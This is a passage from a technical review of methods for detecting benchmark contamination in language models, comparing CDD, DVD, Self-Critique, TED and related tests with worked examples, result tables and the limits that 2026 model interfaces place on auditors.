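None of these studies ran CDD on clean questions before and after later training, so they identify a plausible cause of false alarms but don't measure how many it produces. The high false alarm rates in DETCON came from models that Dong and colleagues had not fine-tuned, so later training can't be the only cause.

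### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Other researchers use agreement between repeated answers as a sign that a model is confident or correct. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced one such method, self-consistency, in 2022. The model writes several worked solutions to a question at a temperature above 0, and the method returns the most common final answer. Suppose 16 solutions to the problem about Martha's crayons give 29 nine times, 38 four times and 42 three times. The method returns 29, with 56% agreement. It compares only the final answers, so all 16 solutions could be far apart in edit distance and have a peakedness of 0.

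Semantic entropy measures agreement in meaning. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and then calculates the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), with the sum over all groups c

Here p(c) is the share of the answers in group c. If eight out of ten answers name Paris and two name Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.50, however the answers are worded. If all ten name Paris, it is 0. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used the method to detect invented answers, reasoning that a model without a real answer will give different ones each time. A low value suggests that the model is confident.

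Neither method conflicts with the idea behind CDD, because a model that has memorised an answer is also confident of it. But one researcher can take the same 50 answers as a sign of reliability and another as a sign of contamination, because none of the three scores measures why the model is confident.

Later findings show that agreement among a model's answers isn't a reliable sign of correctness either. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, taking a majority vote over 16 answers lowered the accuracy of every Olmo 3 model in the diversity study, because each model's answers agreed on the misconception. A model that repeats a wrong answer may therefore have learned a mistake that is common across the web, rather than memorised an error in a leaked solution.

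Voting among a model's repeated answers also adds little accuracy once those answers agree. On GSM8K, voting raised accuracy by 24 percentage points for Olmo 3's base model but by only 0.4 for the final reasoning version, which was already right 93% of the time and whose correct answers were nearly identical in meaning. An uncontaminated model that behaved this way would have low semantic entropy and high self-consistency, and on short answers it could also have high peakedness.

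### Same wording and same meaning

Two answers can express the same idea in different words or different ideas in similar words. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two people to judge whether 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 MATH problems each used the same approach. The two people agreed on 80% of the pairs. The researchers then compared these judgements with two automatic measures, one based on pairs of neighbouring words and one on embeddings.

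Both automatic measures often disagreed with the human judges. In one case, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method with similar notation. The measures rated the two discriminant solutions as further apart than a pair that used different methods. Light rewriting, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, was enough to make solutions with the same approach rate as further apart than solutions with different approaches.

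Correct solutions also share much of their text whatever approach they take, because they restate the conditions, set up the same quantities and present the result in the same form. Lee and colleagues found a median single-word overlap of 61.2%. This isn't enough for CDD to count two answers as close, since a limit of five edits in 100 tokens requires about 95% of the text to match in order.

Identical wording is better evidence of memorisation than identical meaning. Anyone who solves the crayon problem correctly will get 29, and most people will halve 18 on the way, but they can choose different verbs and describe the steps in a different order. CDD's use of edit distance is therefore sensible, and a measure of meaning would probably cause more false alarms on easy questions.

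Lee and colleagues used a language model to count the different approaches among 16 correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, standard reinforcement learning reduced the average from 2.30 to 1.79 but raised first-attempt accuracy from 15% to 28%. Some training methods that reward variety kept the wording diverse while the number of approaches fell further. Such a model could pass CDD because it had learned to paraphrase, whether or not it had seen the questions.

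### Tests that could separate the causes

An auditor who finds high peakedness can change the question or the model and check whether the answers still repeat. Most published evidence on such comparisons concerns accuracy or token probabilities, so applying them to peakedness is partly untested.

**Reworded questions.** Rewording a question should lower the peakedness if the model has tied a memorised answer to the exact text, but not if the model is simply confident. However, a well-memorised answer may survive rewording, especially if the training data also contained rewordings, and an awkward rewording can make a clean question harder. Fu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a method that replaces words with synonyms and treats a drop in token probability as a sign of contamination, since the probability may drop only because the synonyms are rarer. The auditor should therefore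 reword some known clean questions in the same way and compare the two drops. If peakedness falls from 0.6 to 0.1 on the suspect questions but only from 0.6 to 0.5 on the clean ones, the difference is hard to attribute to the rewording alone.

**Changed numbers.** One test changes the numbers in Sela's problem about Roger's house. If the price is $120,000 and the down payment 25%, the amount owed is $63,000 instead of $56,000. A model that still answers $56,000, or uses figures from the original solution, has almost certainly copied it. This is the most informative result of any of these tests, because it shows where the answer came from. Consistent answers of $63,000 suggest that the model is confident rather than contaminated, but a contaminated model may have learned the steps and put in the new numbers. If the answers vary more, the reason is unclear, because the new arithmetic may be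 harder. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that several models reason better with numbers that were common in their pretraining data.

For multiple-choice questions, the auditor can shuffle or remove the options. A model that keeps choosing the old letter after a shuffle has probably memorised it, unless it favours that letter on every question. Reproducing the exact wording of a removed option is stronger evidence of memorisation, unless the option is a number or a name that any correct answer would contain.

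An auditor can write new questions of equal difficulty after the model's training has ended, then compare the peakedness of the model's answers on the new questions and on the benchmark. Similar values suggest that the type of question causes the repetition, while much higher values on the benchmark suggest contamination. The comparison is more informative about the benchmark as a whole than about any one question. It also requires many questions, since with 100 in each group, flag rates of 55% and 50% differ by less than one standard error.

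Equal difficulty is also hard to establish. Fu and colleagues cite a comparison that used a baseline model to control for difficulty and found that OpenAI's models did better on benchmarks published before their release than on later ones. But they also cite work showing that models don't necessarily do worse on newer programming tasks. Even a small difference in subject can distort the results. When Fu and colleagues drew seen and unseen texts from different domains, perplexity appeared to detect training data very well if the seen texts came from the more predictable domain, but did worse than guessing if they came from the less predictable one. Peakedness would probably have the same weakness, because some subjects produce more uniform answers than others.

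One check is to compare the suspect model with a reference model that never trained on the benchmark. If the reference model also repeats the same answers, the question probably allows little variation. If only the suspect model repeats itself, contamination becomes more likely. The comparison is convincing only when the models are similar in size, ability and later training, since each affects how much answers vary. A clean model this similar rarely exists. For an open model, a researcher could train two copies on different halves of the benchmark and use each as the reference for the half it had not seen. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model. Fu and colleagues also report that methods using a reference model's token probabilities came close to guessing in several domains, so having a reference model does not guarantee a useful signal.

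Since skill reduces variety, the auditor can compare models that solve the same share of questions, or look only at correct answers. If one model is still much more repetitive, skill doesn't explain the difference. Contamination might, but so might the rest of the model's training.

Two versions of Olmo 3 were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems from MATH, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. The more varied version had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The more repetitive one had gone through all the later training stages and was answering without its usual written reasoning. Its repetition could be a sign that it had trained on the test, since the algebra set overlapped noticeably with Olmo 3's later training data. But the full sequence of later stages also reduced variety on test sets with almost no overlap, so the comparison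 can't show whether contamination made the algebra answers more repetitive.

Matching on accuracy is also flawed because contamination raises accuracy. A weak model trained on a leaked benchmark may score as well as a stronger clean one, and the auditor would then be comparing two models of different ability. It would be better to match models by their accuracy on a separate set of clean questions.

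### Repetition that confidence does not explain

Defenders of CDD can reply that these causes other than contamination apply mainly to short or predictable answers. A confident model may write `return x + y` every time, but confidence is much less likely to make it reproduce, word for word, a long solution full of one writer's habits.

The published solution to the problem about Roger's house begins "100000(.20)=20000$ down payment". It uses brackets for multiplication, leaves out the zero before the decimal point and puts the dollar sign after the number. Sela's contaminated model reproduced all three. The model also repeated the line about g(g(2)) exactly, but this is much weaker evidence because another solver would have written almost the same line.

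The strength of this reply depends on how unusual the text is. Suppose a solution contains five odd choices, and a clean model would make each of them 10% of the time. If the choices were independent, a clean model would make all five once in 100,000 answers. In practice they are not independent, because a model that picked up one habit from a certain kind of website may have picked up the others there too. Length alone isn't enough, since a 100-token list of the months and how many days each has would be easy to repeat and have no particular origin.

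Fifty identical answers show that the model gives this text a high probability, but the repetition is almost no evidence of where the text came from. Unusual wording points to a source, so an auditor who wants to use this argument has to read the repeated answer and compare it with the published solution.

Sela's results give CDD's defenders some support, since only memorisation produced consistent answers in those experiments. But models that small are rarely both confident and right, so there was little chance of seeing consistent answers from causes other than memorisation.

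Comparing a model's answer with a published solution also fails for implicit contamination. The loop that CodeLlama learned for the two-digit problem doesn't match HumanEval's one-line solution, and a confident programmer might also write a plain loop with a running total.

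## Other measures of variation and reworded test questions

CDD uses edit distance to measure how much a model's answers vary, while other detectors use token probabilities or entropy, or compare answers to two versions of a prompt. Several of these have beaten CDD in tests where CDD did no better than guessing. One of them, DVD, treats high variation as the sign of contamination, the opposite of CDD's rule. Both rules can be right because they suit different degrees of memorisation.

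### How DVD scores a question

DVD, short for Detection via Variance of generation Distribution, dates from January 2026. Like CDD, it starts with 50 temperature samples. For each sample s, it takes the 20 tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, adds up their log probabilities and divides by the number of tokens in the whole answer:

D(s) = (1/|s|) Σ log pᵢ, with the sum over the 20 least likely tokens in s

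The question's score is the variance of D across the 50 answers, and a high variance counts as evidence of contamination. For example, if every answer has 300 tokens and the 20 least likely tokens in one answer have an average log probability of −3 (a probability of about 5%), their log probabilities sum to −60 and D is −60/300, or −0.20. If the average is −1.5 (about 22%), D is −0.10. With 25 answers of each kind, the variance is 0.0025.

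The calculation resembles Min-k% Prob, but it applies to answers the model has just written instead of a published text. It also ignores wording, so two answers with no words in common can have the same D. Fifty identical answers have a variance of 0.

Answer length affects the score. Twenty tokens with log probabilities totalling −60 give −0.20 in a 300-token answer but −0.10 in a 600-token one, so the variance rises even if the answers differ only in length. The DVD paper acknowledges that length, stopping rules and answer format affect the score. It recommends using the same prompts and limits throughout and calibrating the score separately for each kind of task.

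*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model testing, lists DVD as a black-box method. But DVD requires the probability of every token the model writes, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only text.

### Tests on reworded questions

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Illusion of Reasoning* that a model's publisher can deliberately paraphrase benchmark data before training on it, which raises the model's score and evades existing detectors.

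The DVD paper simulated such leaks with Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level mathematics problems, and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. It used a language model to write variants of each question by replacing names and objects, changing the setting, altering the numbers or reordering the text. A second prompt filtered out variants that contained errors or needed a different kind of solution. The paper then fine-tuned models on the remaining variants, either updating all parameters for one pass or using rank-8 LoRA for ten passes.

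The table gives the range of AUCs for four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Min-K%++ is a later version of Min-k% Prob that normalises the token probabilities.

| Benchmark and training | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K%++ | DVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, all parameters | 0.49–0.51 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Omni-MATH, LoRA | 0.50–0.51 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.72–0.77 |
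| SuperGPQA, all parameters | 0.50–0.52 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.71–0.77 |
| SuperGPQA, LoRA | 0.52–0.60 | 0.37–0.50 | 0.36–0.46 | 0.67–0.75 |

CDD performed at chance in almost every setting. Its best results came from the two largest models on SuperGPQA after LoRA training. For the 7B model, the AUC was 0.584 with a standard deviation of 0.011 over ten runs, so the signal was weak but probably real. DVD beat CDD in every setting, and it also did better on Llama 3.1 8B. DVD lost to Min-K%++ once, by 0.667 to 0.681, on Omni-MATH with the largest Qwen model.

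An AUC of 0.73 is still too low for judging individual questions. If the scores of clean and contaminated questions followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean questions would catch only about 22% of contaminated ones. The AUC also depends on the number of tokens used, which is 20 by default. On Omni-MATH with the three-billion-parameter model, it stayed above 0.74 with 18 to 26 tokens but fell to about 0.58 at 5 and 35 tokens. The default is therefore close to the best value for this test, but other tasks may need a different one.

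Perplexity's AUC of 0.37 on SuperGPQA is also a reason for caution, because the published answers to contaminated questions were usually less predictable than those to clean ones. Training on variants with different answers could have caused this. The two groups could also have differed before any training, and that difference might have helped DVD. Scoring the same questions with the original models would show whether they did, since a sound test should then give an AUC of about 0.5. DVD reportedly worked well from the earliest stages of training, but either explanation could produce that result.

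One of their examples shows how much a variant can differ from the original problem. The original gives five real numbers that add up to 8 and whose squares add up to 16, and asks for the largest possible value of one of them, which is 3.2. The variant changes the totals to 10 and 20, which forces all five numbers to be 2. A model that repeated the variant's answer would get the original problem wrong.

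CDD flagged that problem but missed two others whose variants were more heavily reworded. CDD misses a leak when the model's answers to the original question still vary, and training on a heavily reworded variant is less likely to make those answers uniform. The developers instead attribute the misses to CDD being unable to recognise the same logic in differently worded questions, but CDD never compares the two questions.

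### When contamination raises variation and when it lowers it

According to DVD's developers, the method works because a contaminated question makes the model switch between two states. In one, which they call memory adherence, the model confidently follows something it learned in training. In the other, perturbation drift, it departs from what it learned and chooses less likely tokens. On a clean question, it is always in the second state.

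To support this, the developers sampled answers to 100 questions and plotted the summed log probabilities of the least likely tokens. The plot for contaminated questions had two peaks, and the one for clean questions had a single, roughly normal peak. But if the plots pool answers from many questions, two peaks could also come from a mixture of easy and hard questions, even if the model never switches between states on a single question. The developers also describe a contaminated question as having low and stable difficulty across samples, "leading to a high variance score". Stable values have low variance, so only the two-state explanation is consistent with DVD's rule.

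A simple model of the two states shows how variation changes as memorisation grows. Suppose each answer follows memory with probability p and drifts with probability 1 − p. Let g be the gap between the average D in the two states. The overall average lies between them, at a distance of (1 − p)g from the memory average and pg from the drift average. The variance due to switching is therefore:

p × (1 − p)²g² + (1 − p) × p²g² = p(1 − p)g²

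The total variance also includes the variation within each state, v₁ for memory and v₀ for drift:

Var(D) = p v₁ + (1 − p) v₀ + p(1 − p)g²

The switching term is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 1, when every answer follows memory. By contrast, if all the memory answers are near-copies of the greedy answer and none of the drifting ones are, peakedness equals p and keeps rising to 1.

The next table uses the averages from the earlier example, −0.10 for memory and −0.20 for drift, which give a g² of 0.01. It also uses assumed standard deviations for D of 0.01 within the memory state and 0.02 within the drift state.

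| Share of answers that follow memory (p) | Variance from switching (× 10,000) | Total variance, DVD's score (× 10,000) | Peakedness, if memory answers are near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 12.7 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 10.3 | 0.90 |
| 98% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Contamination raises DVD's score as p rises from 0 to about 50%, but the score then falls, and above p = 97% it is lower than for a clean question. In that range, DVD would rate the most heavily memorised questions as the cleanest, while CDD would flag them easily. If most of a benchmark's leaked questions were in this range, DVD's AUC could fall below 0.5.

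CDD was close to chance in the developers' own test, so the memory answers must have varied in wording. If they had been near-copies, even a p of 10% would have given CDD about five close samples out of 50, and it would have flagged the question. The models had probably learned a way to solve the problem but not a fixed text. In that case, peakedness is p multiplied by c, the chance that a memory answer is close to the greedy one. With p at 50% and c at 0.1%, CDD would flag a question only 2.5% of the time at its default threshold, although DVD's score would be near its maximum.

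This agrees with Sela's finding that peakedness appears only once a model reproduces its training text nearly word for word. A partly trained model can therefore have low peakedness and high DVD scores, and a heavily trained one the reverse.

Some evidence suggests that p can come close to 1. In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) report that memorised outputs dominate the samples of heavily contaminated models. After they trained Llama 3.1 on GSM8K's test questions for up to 20 passes, the share of correct sampled answers rose from 71.9% to 99.5%. Correct answers need not be copies, but a rate this high suggests that few samples drifted. They did not run DVD on these models, so the predicted reversal still needs a direct test.

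Hou and colleagues use a measure that should not reverse, called length-normalised entropy. They calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token of the greedy answer and average the results. This average fell as contamination increased. The method needs only one answer, but it requires access to token probabilities, and a confident uncontaminated model will also have low entropy.

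They used the entropy to decide how strongly to disrupt a memorised answer by blocking the model's most probable tokens. With CodeLlama on HumanEval, this left an average gap of 3.7 percentage points between the contaminated models' scores and the original model's. The gap was 4.2 points with perplexity and 5.2 with Min-k% Prob. The comparison didn't include CDD, and it measured how well each method guided a correction, not how well it told leaked questions from clean ones.

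### Why CDD handled reworded leaks in 2024

Dong and colleagues reported that CDD was the only method that remained reliable on implicit contamination. The DVD results appear to contradict this, but the two tests used different variants and different training, and they probably also differ in how difficult they are for CDD.

In the 2024 test, each variant came with another correct solution to the original question, so a model could repeat that solution word for word and be right. The variants in the DVD test could also change the numbers or the setting. A model that had learned the solution to such a variant would have to adapt it to the original question, and its samples could differ at each change. Solutions to olympiad problems also tend to be longer than HumanEval functions.

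The 2024 models were also trained much more heavily, with up to 20 passes over the leaked items and learning rates that included 0.001 and 0.0002. The DVD experiments used one pass or ten. Their learning rate is printed as "1e5", presumably a misprint for 0.00001, which is 20 to 100 times smaller than those two rates. Such light training is less likely to produce the fixed answers that CDD detects.

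CDD may also have benefited from DETCON's clean answers, which came from models without added fine-tuning.

The two results are therefore compatible. CDD can detect a reworded leak if the model has trained on it enough to repeat one solution, but it is likely to miss a leak that has only taught the model an approach. A direct test would train one model on the same variants for several passes, hold out other questions from the benchmark, and run both detectors after each pass. If the two-state model is right, DVD would detect the leaks first and CDD would later outperform it.

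### Asking the model for a different answer

Tao and colleagues developed Self-Critique to detect leaks during reinforcement learning. It tests whether a model can depart from its usual answer by asking for a different one, rather than by random sampling. The tester first collects the model's greedy answer. A second prompt then repeats the question, includes that answer and asks for another line of reasoning or an alternative solution. The model answers greedily both times.

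The tester calculates the entropy at each token of both answers, which gives two sequences, E₁ and E₂. The shorter one gets zeros at the end to make the lengths equal. The score is their cosine similarity, reduced if the answers differ in length:

Score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (shorter length / longer length)

For example, if E₁ is (0, 1, 0, 1) and E₂ is (0, 1, 0), the cosine is 0.71 and the length ratio is 0.75, so the score is 0.53. A high score means the model was certain and uncertain at the same points in both answers. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could not leave a path that training had rewarded.

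Matching by position is a weakness. If the second answer had the entropies (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), it would have the same pattern as E₁, shifted by one extra token at the start, but the cosine would be 0. Real sequences are less extreme, but an added opening phrase could still make two similar answers look different.

Tao and colleagues also built detectors that each changed only one part of CDD. Comparing them shows how much of the improvement comes from replacing edit distance and how much from the way the tester prompts the model. The AUCs are averages over two sets of AIME problems and two sets of logic puzzles.

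| Detector | How the tester gets different answers | Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDD | Random sampling | Edit distance | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Entropy-Temp | Random sampling | Entropy | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Entropy-Noise | Unfamiliar text before the question | Entropy | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Self-Critique | Request for a different answer | Entropy | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Replacing edit distance with entropy raised the AUC by only 0.05 and 0.02. Replacing random sampling with a request for a different answer added another 0.14 and 0.12. The prompt also has to include the model's first answer. When Tao and colleagues asked for an unconventional approach without including that answer, the results fell to near chance.

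The individual results are uncertain because the test sets are small. Each AIME set has 15 leaked and 15 clean problems, so Self-Critique's AUC of 0.72 with Qwen has a standard error of about 0.09. On one set of 100 logic puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for Self-Critique's AUC with Qwen was 0.56 to 0.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for CDD. Entropy-Noise had a higher AUC than Self-Critique on that set, 0.77, but only 0.45 with DeepSeek-Math.

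Self-Critique also beat CDD when the reinforcement learning used human preferences instead of checkable answers. Across four training methods, Self-Critique's AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 and CDD's from 0.44 to 0.56.

Earlier exposure to test questions can interfere with the method. Tao and colleagues leaked half of GSM8K's test questions to a small Qwen model during reinforcement learning. The AUC was 0.59 over all the questions, 0.88 on the tenth least likely, judging by perplexity, to have been in pretraining, and 0.54 on a random tenth. They conclude that pretraining leaks make later ones harder to detect. This is plausible, since a model may already be unable to deviate from a solution it memorised in pretraining. But perplexity is a poor guide to pretraining exposure, and the selected questions may also have differed in difficulty or style.

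Self-Critique needs two answers per question instead of CDD's 51. It also needs token probabilities, but only for the most likely tokens at each step. On the 2025 AIME problems, its AUC was 0.70 using the top three tokens at each step and 0.72 using the top 50.

### Comparing answers to two versions of a question

Some methods use paired questions and need only text. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares how well models do on a benchmark question and on a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has memorised the question should do better on the original wording, while one that only has the skill should do equally well on both. Testing the same model on both versions avoids a common problem with comparing different models, which is that newer ones are both more capable and more likely to have seen the benchmark.

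The difference in accuracy between original and reworded questions is small if a leak also helps the model on the reworded ones. In Singh's LeakScale experiment, exposure raised accuracy almost as much on reworded tasks as on the original ones, so this comparison would have missed nearly all of the gain.

Zhao, Li and Yang (2024), in *CAP*, also modify questions, but they compare a benchmark's training set with its test set. They shuffle multiple-choice options, change an irrelevant year or reword a text, then calculate:

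PCR = performance on the original questions / consistency between the original and modified answers

A much higher ratio of accuracy to consistency on the test set than on the training set suggests that the test questions leaked, while the reverse suggests ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose consistency is 0.8 on both sets, and accuracy is 0.8 on the training set and 0.6 on the test set. The ratios are then 1.0 for training and 0.75 for test, which suggests fine-tuning. The result applies to a whole dataset, so the method can't replace CDD for single questions.

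Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that training on a dataset always raises its ratio, but one step reverses an inequality. Greater consistency lowers the ratio, so if training raised accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 and consistency from 0.6 to 1.0, the ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.8. The support for the method is therefore experimental. Zhao and colleagues tested it on seven models and four financial benchmarks and concluded that the specialised financial models had mostly been fine-tuned without intentional contamination.

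### Comparing whole sets of answers

CDD and DVD each reduce 50 answers to one number, which discards most of the information in them. Sela suggests two general statistical tests that compare whole sets of samples, but did not try them on contamination. One is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two sets of answers, X and Y, and a similarity function k, it can be written as:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

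The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the last measures similarity between them. The result is close to 0 if both sets come from the same distribution. The other test is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and check whether it does better than chance on answers it was not trained on.

Either test could detect a shift that leaves the answers varied, such as a preference for one of several methods. But the tester has to choose how to represent the answers, for example with embeddings, and what to compare them with. Comparing them with answers from an earlier version of the model would show every effect of the later training, not only contamination. Answers to a paraphrased question might differ because of the new wording. Sela leaves open whether such tests can detect models that have learned from a leak without memorising it.

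## Auditing a model that can only be queried

Dong and colleagues designed CDD for models that return only text, and their 2024 paper applied it to two versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. CDD flagged 41% of HumanEval's problems for the later version, and they took this as a sign of contamination. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody knew how often CDD would flag an uncontaminated model of the same ability. A more basic obstacle for auditors in 2026 is that several leading models no longer let users set the temperature.

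### The 2023 versions of ChatGPT

Dong and colleagues tested OpenAI's 0613 and 1106 versions, from June and November 2023. They used the same strict settings as in their tests of published code models (α = 0 and ξ = 0.2), so CDD flagged a problem only if at least 11 of the 50 samples exactly matched the greedy answer.

Dong and colleagues compared HumanEval with two other sets of problems. HumanEval_R contains the same programming tasks, but with a different line naming the function and its inputs, task descriptions translated into German, French and Chinese, and different example cases. The hidden tests that mark each program stay the same. CodeForces2305 contains 90 problems from the easiest level of the CodeForces site, all published since May 2023. The paper gives April 2023 as the end of ChatGPT's training data, so that data is unlikely to include these problems.

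| Problems | Version | Solved at the first attempt | Average peakedness | Problems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | June | 61.3% | 0.131 | 23.8% |
| HumanEval | November | 72.5% | 0.233 | 41.5% |
| HumanEval_R | June | 43.0% | 0.046 | 9.8% |
| HumanEval_R | November | 46.8% | 0.059 | 11.0% |
| CodeForces2305 | June | 6.2% | 0.005 | 0% |
| CodeForces2305 | November | 7.9% | 0.006 | 0% |

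The best evidence for contamination is the change between ChatGPT's June and November versions. On the original HumanEval, the share of problems solved rose by 11.2 percentage points, and the number CDD flagged rose from 39 to 68. On the rewritten problems, the share solved rose by only 3.8 points, and the number flagged rose from 16 to 18. If ChatGPT had simply become better at programming, or its answers had become less varied on every subject, both sets should have shown a similar change.

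A leak is also plausible. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 25% of HumanEval overlapped with GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 is a different model, but it comes from the same company and period.

### How far difficulty explains the result

Dong and colleagues argue that difficulty can't explain the repetition, because it fell sharply when the same tasks were rewritten. But the November version's pass rate also fell, from 72% to 47%. A model that had been reciting leaked solutions would do worse on the rewritten problems, but so would an uncontaminated model that understands Chinese less well than English or gets less helpful examples.

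A small loss of confidence in each token could explain the drop in exact repetition. Suppose every answer has 69 tokens, the average length of a HumanEval solution, and a sample matches each token of the greedy answer with the same probability. Average peakedness then falls by three quarters, from 0.233 to 0.059, when the probability per token falls only from 0.979 to 0.960. This is only a rough guide, because real problems differ in length and difficulty.

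The CodeForces problems are a weak control because they were too hard for ChatGPT, which failed on more than 90% of attempts. Wrong programs usually differ from one another, so CDD would have flagged few of these problems anyway. CDD flagged none of the 90, which would normally put its false positive rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, but only for problems this hard. New problems that ChatGPT solves 72% of the time would have made a better control, because the false positive rate could be much higher on them.

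Even a well-matched comparison can fail to show why a model does better on a benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) measured how well coding agents located the right files in benchmark tasks and in matched control tasks. The agents did better on the benchmark tasks, but the main confidence intervals included zero. According to the paper, the comparison measures a difference associated with the benchmark and doesn't identify training contamination as the cause.

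### TED: scoring without the repeated answers

Dong and colleagues also proposed a way to correct a contaminated model's score. TED, short for Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution, uses the same greedy answer and 50 samples as CDD, and applies two rules before marking them:

1. Drop every sample that is at most two edits from the greedy answer.
2. If several of the remaining samples are identical, keep only one.

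The corrected score is the share of the remaining samples that pass the tests. As in CDD, the greedy answer stands in for the memorised solution, so removing its near-copies should leave the answers the model would have given without the leak.

The next table shows how each rule changed the share of problems solved as a model's exposure to the leaked problems increased. The last column subtracts TED's score for the clean model (0.209) from its score for the contaminated one to show how much of the inflation remained.

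| Exposures | Uncorrected | Duplicates removed | Near-copies removed | Both rules (TED) | Inflation left after TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.209 | – |
| 1 | 0.257 | 0.244 | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0.553 | 0.486 | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.155 |
| 14 | 0.846 | 0.740 | 0.335 | 0.321 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.320 | 0.308 | 0.099 |

After 20 exposures, TED cut the score from 0.930 to 0.308, while the clean model's score hardly changed. Most of the effect came from dropping near-copies. The paper's abstract reports this as a 66.9% reduction, which is relative to the full score of 0.930. Contamination had inflated the score by 0.711, and TED removed about 86% of that inflation.

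TED corrected much less after light exposure. One exposure raised the uncorrected score by 0.038, and 0.032 of that remained after correction. Like CDD, TED misses a leak that improves a model's answers without making them repetitive. The model with seven exposures also had a corrected score of 0.364, higher than the model with 20, so TED can't reliably rank models with different amounts of contamination.

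On HumanEval, TED lowered the June version of ChatGPT's score from 61.3% to 55.4% and the November version's from 72.5% to 59.6%. The gap between them shrank from 11.2 points to 4.3, close to the 3.8-point gap on the rewritten problems. The similar gaps are consistent with contamination, but TED lowers the score of any model that repeats correct answers, so the November version would have lost more whatever the reason for its repetition.

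### How TED can penalise a clean model

Suppose an uncontaminated, confident model answers a question correctly in 40 of 50 samples. Of these, 32 are within two edits of the greedy answer, and the other eight are correct programs written differently. The ten wrong answers all differ. The model's uncorrected score is 80%. TED drops the 32 near-copies and leaves 18 samples, of which eight are correct, so the corrected score is 44%.

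A weaker model might give 25 correct and 25 wrong answers, all different and none close to its greedy answer. TED leaves its score at 50%, so the weaker model now ranks above the stronger one.

TED can also raise a score. If the 32 near-copies in the first example were wrong and eight of the other 18 samples were correct, the score would go from 16% to 44%. If all 50 samples were near-copies, TED would remove them all, leaving the share of correct answers undefined. The tester would have to either count the question as a failure or leave it out, and either choice could change the benchmark score considerably if many questions were easy.

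Short answers are especially prone to this problem because the two-edit limit is the same for answers of any length. In the four-token answer `return x + y`, two edits can change half the tokens. The wrong answer `return x - y` is only one edit away, so TED would drop it along with the correct one.

The clean model in the table lost only one percentage point, but it solved just 22% of the problems and rarely repeated its answers. A current model that solves most of a benchmark and gives much the same program each time could lose far more. Raising the limit above two edits strengthens the correction, but Dong and colleagues found that it also slightly lowers the clean model's score.

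### What interfaces allow in 2026

CDD needs a greedy answer and samples drawn at a known temperature. In 2023, Dong and colleagues could request both through OpenAI's interface. But many current models first write reasoning that the user may not see in full, and their makers restrict the sampling settings.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p settings, along with requests for token probabilities, when reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so an auditor may still be able to run CDD on the first two much as designed. The result would describe the model with reasoning off, while the suspect benchmark score may come from the model with reasoning on.

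Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values for these settings produce an error. The interface also rejects prefilling, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's reply. An auditor therefore can't use the most direct way to have the model continue a published solution, but can still put the beginning of the solution in the question and ask for the rest.

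Kimi, the model family from the Chinese company Moonshot, has similar limits. According to its documentation, users of a model that supports reasoning can't change the temperature, the top-p of 0.95 or the limit of one answer per request.

Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it, as happens with Claude Sonnet 5 according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An auditor who asks for one answer at temperature 0 and 50 at 0.8 would then get 51 random samples and mistake one of them for the greedy answer. Suppose 40% of the model's answers are copies of a memorised solution and the rest all differ. The supposed greedy answer would be a copy in 40% of audits, giving a peakedness of about 0.4, and a different answer in the other 60%, giving a peakedness of about 0, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same question.

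Without a greedy answer, the auditor can compare every sample with every other one, as in the most general version of CDD. But exceeding the default threshold of 0.01 then requires at least 13 close pairs out of 1,225. Five identical answers form only 10 pairs, so CDD would no longer flag the question, while six form 15 and would be enough. The score is also comparable with published ones only if the company discloses the temperature it uses and that temperature is 0.8.

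Even where users can request temperature 0, a hosted model may not return the same text every time. Servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the calculations. If two tokens have almost equal probabilities, this can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the answer may then differ. An auditor should request the temperature-0 answer several times and report how often it changes.

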